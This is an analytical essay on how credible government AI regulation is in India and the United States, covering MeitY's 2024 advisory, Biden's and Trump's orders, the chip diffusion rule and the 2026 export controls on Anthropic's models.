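The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. This protection, known as safe harbour, depends on due diligence, which the government defined in its intermediary rules of 2021. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of content, such as impersonation and deliberate falsehood, that intermediaries must make reasonable efforts to keep off their services. An intermediary that breaks the rules loses safe harbour and may face prosecution.

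Sinha explains that advisories have no statutory force and only inform the public about existing law. The March advisory named the Act and the rules in its subject line, but cited no provision that would let MeitY demand prior approval. AZB & Partners also considered the revised version non-binding, and cited a statement by Vaishnaw to that effect.

A company could still face legal consequences for ignoring an advisory. Tripathy separates the clauses that restate Rule 3 from the rest. A company that fails to act against impersonation breaches the rule itself and may lose safe harbour, whatever the advisory's legal status. But the permission clause did not restate an existing rule, and Tripathy considers it arguably an overreach because MeitY was creating a licensing system for AI without any power under the Act to do so.

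Even the link to safe harbour was doubtful for chatbots. The Internet Governance Project notes that the 2021 rules' definitions of intermediaries and publishers do not explicitly cover AI models. The rules were written for companies that carry other people's words, but Gemini had generated its own answer about Modi. Sinha also counted 17 court petitions against the rules.

The permission requirement was easy to issue because it rested on this doubtful authority. MeitY did not need a vote in parliament or an amendment to the rules, only a two-page letter signed by an official. TechCrunch reported that MeitY published neither the original letter nor its replacement online. Such a letter gives firms very little evidence that a government is serious, whereas passing a statute gives them some because it takes time and political effort.

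Withdrawing the advisory was easy for the same reasons. MeitY needed only to issue another letter, and it gave up a power that it might well have lost in court. Ministers could also say that they had never imposed anything binding. In 2015, the government had similarly released a draft encryption policy, withdrawn it within a month and blamed a junior officer for the drafting. Sinha compares the two episodes, but notes that in 2024 the government was defiant rather than contrite.

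In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to prepare for a new rule, preparing early was worthwhile only if the chance of enforcement was above 62.5%. Few firms would put the chance that high for a requirement that the responsible minister had called non-binding after three days. But the withdrawal was no more binding than the requirement, and MeitY could have restored the permission clause with a third letter, so a cautious investor had little reason to treat its removal as permanent.

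### Was the quick reversal a strength?

Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) that the issue and withdrawal of the advisory showed the "nimbleness and agility" of Indian policy. On this reading, the government moved from approval to self-regulation once it saw the problem, while remaining concerned about deepfakes. Nachiappan expected the change to encourage OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring untested models to India.

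This argument has some merit. A mistaken rule does more damage the longer it lasts, because firms spend money on compliance or cancel projects, and two weeks is too short for much of either. The government would have done more harm by defending the permission clause for a year to protect its reputation for firmness.

However, if MeitY had published a draft and asked for comments, the founders and lawyers would have made the same objections, and it could have corrected the advisory before anyone had to comply. Nachiappan himself identifies the advisory's critical problem as the lack of information about its scope and effects, which is the kind of problem people point out in a consultation. MeitY deserves credit for retreating quickly, but it needed to do so only because it had issued the advisory just as quickly.

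Nachiappan also argues that regulatory confusion had not deterred investors, and cites partnerships between the chipmaker Nvidia and two Indian groups, Reliance and Tata. But Nvidia announced these in September 2023, about six months before the advisory, so they are not evidence of how investors reacted to it. He also observes more broadly that almost all the large American technology companies were moving into India. This is more relevant, but India's large population could explain it regardless of what MeitY did.

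No public report appears to identify a firm that delayed or withheld a product in India because of the advisory. This is weak evidence that none did, since a firm could have postponed a launch for two weeks without telling anyone, and announcing the delay might have antagonized the ministry. The Internet Governance Project warned at the time that growing state control might drive companies elsewhere, though it expected India's size to keep it attractive.

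The reversal showed firms that loud criticism could get a strict measure withdrawn within two weeks. This probably made them somewhat more confident that India would keep its rules light, at least if they were prominent enough to be heard, and less willing to prepare for the next strict measure. Nachiappan writes that "the hammer will be nearby" if the government needs it. A firm deciding whether to invest would want to know what would lead the government to use it, but neither advisory specified this.

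### Explaining the two changes of course

The three test questions, about aims, new information and the wish to be bound, have different answers for the permission requirement and for its withdrawal.

Disagreement within the government seems to explain most of the shift from "no law" in April 2023 to a permission requirement in March 2024. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed 17 anonymous officials, executives, lawyers and other specialists. They found that MeitY favoured a light touch while others in government wanted to do more, and one official involved in AI policy said MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. Another official suggested that the March advisory resulted from a different agency's influence.

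That last claim should be treated with some caution, because by then people had good reason to disown the advisory. AZB & Partners, relying on press reports, traced the contents of both versions to discussions inside MeitY about the Digital India Act. Both accounts could be true if, for example, MeitY had prepared the duties on content and someone else wanted the permission clause, but there is no public evidence of who drafted which parts.

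New information explains little here. ChatGPT had been available for four months when Vaishnaw made his statement, and a well-informed official could have predicted that a chatbot would eventually say something offensive about a politician. There is also no sign that the government wanted to bind itself in 2023. The episode does not resemble the hold-up in the data centre example either, because Google could have withdrawn Gemini from India far more easily than it could have moved a building, and the ministers were reacting to a political answer just before an election.

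The withdrawal is closer to time inconsistency, since two of the three answers fit. MeitY had announced a strict duty that no company could have been ready to meet, because there was no procedure for seeking permission. Enforcing it would have meant blocking most of the chatbots in the country. The ministry's aims are unlikely to have changed in two weeks, and it could have foreseen what it learned in that time.

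The third does not, because a ministry that wanted to be held to its announcement is unlikely to have chosen an instrument with so little legal force. The theory also assumes that the original announcement was the best policy at the time, which is hard to argue for a requirement with undefined terms and no way to apply for permission. The ministry may have made a mistake in haste and then corrected it, which would explain the withdrawal at least as well as the theory does.

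### From guidelines towards a law

The replacement advisory was still in force in November 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu published their study. None of the industry representatives they spoke to supported a separate AI law, and most of the civil society representatives agreed that India should not adopt a comprehensive one for the time being. In November 2025, the government published its India AI Governance Guidelines, which set out principles rather than a new law. It said that a law covering all sectors was not needed at that stage. This position was more careful than the 2023 statement because it openly left room for a later law, but the government still did not tell firms what would prompt one.

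The government followed a more orderly process for its 2026 rules on synthetic content, publishing a draft in October 2025 and changing it after consultation. An official said in an interview carried by LexisNexis that the final version exempted automatic enhancement by smartphone cameras and special effects in films. The government also shortened the time limits for removing content, which in early 2024 had been 36 hours after a court order, an official notice or a complaint from an impersonated person, and 24 hours after a complaint about intimate or impersonating images. The official argued that a post can do all its damage within the old limits, and that most companies had needed only an hour or two to remove content.

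These rules overlap with the labelling and metadata clause of March 2024 and are stricter in places, but companies saw a draft and could object before the rules were final. A firm may find it easier to plan its spending around a stricter rule introduced this way than around a mild one issued by letter with immediate effect.

The promise not to legislate has weakened. In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that existing laws had dealt with the first challenges of AI but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework combining technical measures and regulation (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a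 month*, 2026). On 23 October, he told a conference in New Delhi that the risks of AI now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

Vaishnaw was also the minister who told parliament in 2023 that no law was under consideration, so a change of minister cannot explain the shift. New information is a more plausible explanation now than it was in 2024. Officials now cite AI-assisted cyberattacks, and 2026 models are far more capable in that field than 2023 models were. But officials also cite deepfakes, which had already prompted MeitY's December 2023 advisory.

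India could pass an AI law and still regulate fairly lightly. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw said industry would have to take the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, and Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) likewise describes a key role for industry in regulation. However, investors have more at stake than in 2024, because those who build data centres in response to India's tax holiday will find it hard to leave if the later rules are severe.

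On 6 December 2026, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper had been delayed amid global concern about AI and encryption. The paper was by then about four weeks late, so the most recent developments can explain only part of the delay. Firms in India know that the minister wants a law, but not which duties it would contain or when they would begin.

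## United States, 2023 to 2025: orders revoked when the presidency changed

In October 2023, President Joe Biden, a Democrat, issued an order that imposed duties on AI developers. His Republican successor, Donald Trump, revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025, whereas in India the same government had made and withdrawn the promises. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order, which it called "dangerous", so for the last six months of his term companies knew that the order's survival depended on the election.

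### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 consisted mostly of instructions to the government. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies. Section 4.2, however, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from private companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health.

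Companies had to report what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they protected both against theft and attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour, and what they had done in response. Until the government wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to include the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software attacks, the manipulation of events and self-replication. The order did not require models to pass any test or developers to get permission before releasing them.

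The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Commerce could change these figures as the technology advanced.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Like India's ministry, he used an existing law because the legislature had not passed a new one. He had a stronger legal basis than the ministry, since the Act expressly lets a president demand information from companies to assess the industries that supply national defence.

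The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also controls exports, sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent requirement to report every quarter on plans for the following six months. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about 333 hours each if there were 15, or two months of one employee's time. The comment period closed 25 days before the election, and BIS had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

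### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that he rescinded that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, and AI came up only in the title of the revoked order.

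Three days later, Trump signed another order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2025). It directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and directed the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "dominance" in AI. The review came after the revocation, so it is hard to argue that the new government changed policy because of something it had learned.

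The instruction to collect reports ended immediately, and the unfinished rule on quarterly reporting lost its basis. Other work survived the revocation because agencies had issued it separately. The standards agency, NIST, kept its voluntary guidance on generative AI available. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its two memoranda on the government's use of AI, but the new versions kept chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

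The legal powers behind the order also survived. Congress had not changed the Defense Production Act. Biden had also used a national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in 2015, to seek reports on foreign customers who trained large models on American cloud services. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that this emergency remained in effect. A later president could therefore bring back similar duties almost as quickly as Trump ended them, so developers had no assurance that their relief from reporting would last.

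Commerce had set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to study and test advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before release. Biden's order had not named the institute, so the revocation did not close it. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to start opposing burdensome foreign rules, but also to keep making voluntary agreements with developers and to lead tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

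The voluntary testing outlasted the compulsory reporting, probably because both administrations wanted to know whether new models threatened national security and companies were willing to cooperate. Either side could have ended the testing at any time, so its survival does not show that voluntary arrangements are generally more durable.

### The diffusion rule

Biden's last major AI measure was a regulation, which is formally harder to undo than an executive order. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president. It required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that favoured close allies. It would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues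 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* also describes new security requirements for storing advanced chips.

BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for a few provisions. The 120 days would end on 15 May 2025, almost four months into Trump's term. The Biden administration would bear none of the burden of enforcing its rule and had no say in whether its successor enforced it. Companies still had to take the rule seriously, because Trump might have kept a measure aimed partly at China. On Trump's first full day in office, Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) advised AI companies to evaluate the new controls.

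On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. In January, BIS had written in the Federal Register that the controls were "necessary to protect U.S. national security". Its new head, Jeffery Kessler, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The chipmaker Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS also promised a "much simpler" replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

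However, the press release could not repeal the regulation, and the formal repeal took another 18 months. In June 2025, Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, said she would still advise a client to comply with the published rules. "Either fix it or don't," she told an advisory committee, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

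Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the press release. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, that the diffusion rule was still legally in force. It also found that the policy of not enforcing the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce was legally required to submit to Congress before the policy could take effect. Pillsbury reported that Commerce had not done so.

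The confusion extended to an older requirement, dating from November 2023, for a licence to send certain chips to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The diffusion rule had moved this requirement to another section of the regulations, so companies asked whether it had lapsed too. BIS issued guidance confirming that it still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

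BIS finally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights, on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to advanced chips, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not mention the repeal in its official notice (BIS, 2026).

### What early preparation would have cost

In the earlier example, preparing for a new safety rule cost a firm 10 if it started early and 16 if it rushed. A firm that spent the 10 in January 2025 would have lost it in May, except for any value the work had for other reasons. If that value was 4, the firm would have lost 6, while a firm that had not prepared would have lost nothing.

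Firms in the example could wait for the government to confirm the rule before rushing to comply, but firms facing the BIS rule could not, because BIS announced its decision two days before the deadline. A firm that waited until April and then hurried to comply could have lost more than one that started in January.

The actual loss would have depended on what the firm had bought. Procedures for classifying model weights under the new export category became useless, but better security for chips and weights and the work of identifying customers kept their value because controls on China remained. Companies that prepared early for the 2023 order would have lost much less. They lost the time spent on government reports, but the tests they reported still helped them find faults in their models. No company appears to have published what it spent on either measure.

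A firm could also lose money by trusting the rescission. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted many American-owned operators. All five countries had been in the second tier under Biden's rule. A foreign company that expanded its data centres there after May 2025, believing such restrictions were gone, immediately faced them again. Data centres that already provided large amounts of computing to Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This resembles the hold-up example, since the government imposed worse terms after the owners had built. BIS justified the new country restrictions by the risk that buyers would divert chips, so it may also have acted because its view of the danger had changed.

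### A kept promise and a lost baseline

The administration can fairly argue that it kept its word, since Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and voters elected him. Biden had imposed the reporting duty without a vote in Congress, and his officials issued the diffusion rule in their last week. If an outgoing president could bind his successor in this way, elections would matter less. The administration also considered the rules bad for American companies, which gave it good reason to act before those companies spent more on compliance.

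Critics reply that companies lost a stable baseline. Before January 2025, a developer knew which models it had to report, to whom and on what subjects. The federal duty then ended, and states began to write their own rules. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, so the largest developers still had to track their training against it, but under different duties to a state government.

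This complaint is only partly convincing for the 2023 order, whose baseline had existed for less than 15 months and consisted of a survey and an unfinished rule. The complaint is much stronger for the diffusion rule, and even someone who dislikes the rule can make it. Laird objected that BIS had neither enforced nor repealed it. If BIS had repealed the rule promptly, it would have respected the election result just as well, and companies would have known which law applied.

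Time inconsistency explains little of this episode. The government's aims changed with the president, as expected if Trump won, and no new information about AI seems to have prompted the revocation. It is less clear whether Biden wanted to bind his successor. The quarterly reporting rule would have made the reporting duty somewhat harder to remove, but BIS proposed it only eight weeks before the election and could have started much earlier if durability had been a priority.

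Before the election, a developer that thought the two candidates equally likely to win would have put the order's chance of survival at about 50%. That is below the 62.5% at which early preparation became worthwhile in the earlier example, so waiting would have been cheaper.

### Making a light touch last

Trump then faced Biden's problem in reverse. His administration wanted companies to count on light regulation, but the next president could revoke his orders, and states could regulate in the meantime. The action plan he ordered in January, published on 23 July 2025, recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. These were recommendations to federal agencies, and a later administration could drop them.

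Congress had already considered a stronger measure. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure so that it would qualify for the special budget procedure, which requires only a simple majority. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

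The vote overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. But the result showed companies that even a Congress controlled by the president's party would not make them this promise. Supporters tried again by seeking to attach a ban to the annual defence bill, but dropped the idea in early December.

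The moratorium would have been a commitment device that bound the states. It would have lasted through the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, and a new president could not have ended it alone. But the federal government could still have imposed strict duties of its own at any time, so the moratorium would not have protected companies from federal policy reversals. It also would not have given the public federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

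On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to restrain state AI regulation by executive order. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked two federal agencies to consider whether they could override state rules under their existing powers. He singled out Colorado's AI law for criticism. The order did not cancel any state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers granted by Congress, can override a state law, and a court can strike one down only if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Trump implicitly accepted this by telling his advisers to draft legislation for a single national framework that would leave states free to act on matters such as child safety.

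A federal statute could have given companies more assurance than an executive order. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and one order that Trump signed on 20 January 2025 revoked dozens of them. Repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and the president's agreement, or two-thirds of both houses without it. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. A statute can also give companies rights they can defend in court, whereas Trump's January 2025 order on AI contains the usual clause under which it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government.

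Statutes have limits too, because Congress can amend them and, as the diffusion rule shows, officials can stop enforcing a measure that remains on the books. A statute that let states or private parties sue would be harder to neglect. A company that wants light rules faces a different risk, that an administration could find strict powers in other laws, such as those on export controls.

The earlier examples suggest that turnover weakens promises of strict rules more than promises of light ones, at least over a short period. A 50% chance of reversal would stop a firm from preparing for strict rules, but the firm considering a data centre would build under a promise of light rules unless the chance of a breach was above 80%. If every election brings a 50% chance of reversal, the chance of at least one reversal is 75% after two elections and 87.5% after three. By then the firm would have earned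 some of its return, so it might still build, but it would prefer projects that pay back quickly.

The light-touch approach to regulation changed without an election. In June 2026, Trump issued an order on frontier models with voluntary terms, then imposed export controls on two of the models.

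## United States, June 2026: a voluntary order, then export controls on two models

The change of course began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 but let only a select group of companies use it. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), the plan was for these companies to repair security holes before hackers obtained the same abilities.

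On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release such models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States. Also in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models early. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described this as very similar to the system under Biden. The comparison is fair for testing, which was also voluntary under Biden.

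The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May. According to Lawfare, it called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said of the order that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening.

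According to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026), Sacks worried that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. The second worry is about credibility, because a president who sets up a vetting system makes it easier for a successor to require it. The administration itself resorted to compulsion about three weeks later, through export controls rather than mandatory vetting.

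### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a benchmarking process and a voluntary framework.

The benchmarks would measure how good AI models were at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The benchmarks were to be classified, so a developer could not tell from published text whether its model was covered and would have to ask.

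Under the voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The 30 days ended at that release, so the public might wait much longer.

Section 3(c) addressed fears of licensing. It reads "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Officials made the clause sound stronger than its wording. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) left out the words "in this section". Sacks wrote on X that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

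The law firm Skadden was more careful. Its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warned that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners doing defensive security work.

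Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

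In US export law, "foreign person" broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any company incorporated abroad. The term covered some of Anthropic's staff. Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models, but the requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone that night, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains. It could perhaps have kept a few American organisations connected, but their foreign employees would still have needed licences.

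Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS, the agency behind the diffusion rule, can send one to tell a company that a particular export now requires a licence, without publishing a draft or inviting comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences.

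Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

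Both grounds were open to challenge. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but never its weights, and BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence, that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train their own models. It finds this defence weak, because BIS had earlier decided that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners.

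Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the legal framework plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the courts little time to rule.

Biden's diffusion rule already included a published control on model weights. BIS had declined to enforce the rule since May 2025 but had not yet repealed it. Neither of the grounds that Mayer Brown lists relies on that rule, and the administration instead improvised a private control 13 months after it stopped enforcing the rule.

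### Two accounts of the same Friday

Both sides agree that someone found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and that the government heard about it. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors and suppliers, found the workaround. The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

Sacks gave the government's version on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the weakness and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he did not think the risk was serious, and the administration then acted reluctantly. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several of Fox's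 sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order.

The government may have had other grounds for the export controls. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the controls. Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

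Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the finding was narrow and exposed a few minor software flaws, all previously known. A source close to the company told Fox that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, added that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws.

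Anthropic is the only source for much of this. It ran the comparison with other models itself, and it reported that the Commerce Department's testers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The complaint that Lutnick gave no reasons is better supported, because Bloomberg saw the letter. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Their support is some evidence in Anthropic's favor, though weaker evidence than testing the model would provide.

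The security concern was reasonable. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If the public could have unlocked those abilities through Fable 5, the government could hardly have spent months writing a regulation before acting. But officials did not show publicly that the reported method unlocked any such abilities. Two weeks after the controls ended, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

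Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial harder to believe when he celebrated the controls and said they proved the Pentagon right, as Rozenshtein recounts.

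### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reported on 25 June that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

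OpenAI complied the next day. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), it gave officials the names of proposed customers and the officials responded. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release and said it should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote, as teiss reports, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

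The arrangement broadly resembled the June order, under which a company and the government would also choose early users together. But the agencies had not yet built the framework, and early access under the order was meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order gave officials no say over ordinary customers.

No law required OpenAI to agree. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of export controls probably does not fully explain its decision. But OpenAI agreed just after its main competitor had lost two models overnight. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. OpenAI had to wait until early July to release GPT-5.6 more widely.

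### How the controls ended

Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on 26 June and withdrew them in a third on 30 June.

| Who was given access | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans at home | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | No licence needed |
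| Approved organisations' foreign employees | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | No licence needed |
| Other foreign persons | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models | No licence needed |

The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government cleared Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Commerce knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to anyone. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

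The third letter tied the withdrawal of the controls to three commitments by Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, lists these as proactively looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for current and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

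Anthropic published a longer and more specific list of undertakings the same day:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers.
- It would quickly tell the government about significant ways around its safeguards, and share its threat reports before publication.
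- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

Anthropic said it was already doing some of this work, and it did not identify which items Commerce had insisted on. Apart from the promise to report malicious activity, the three commitments in the letter are hard to measure. Commerce would largely decide for itself whether the company had been proactive enough.

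Anthropic added a safeguard that, by the company's own count, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The safeguard also affects users, because it blocks more harmless requests than before and an older model has to take over some routine coding work.

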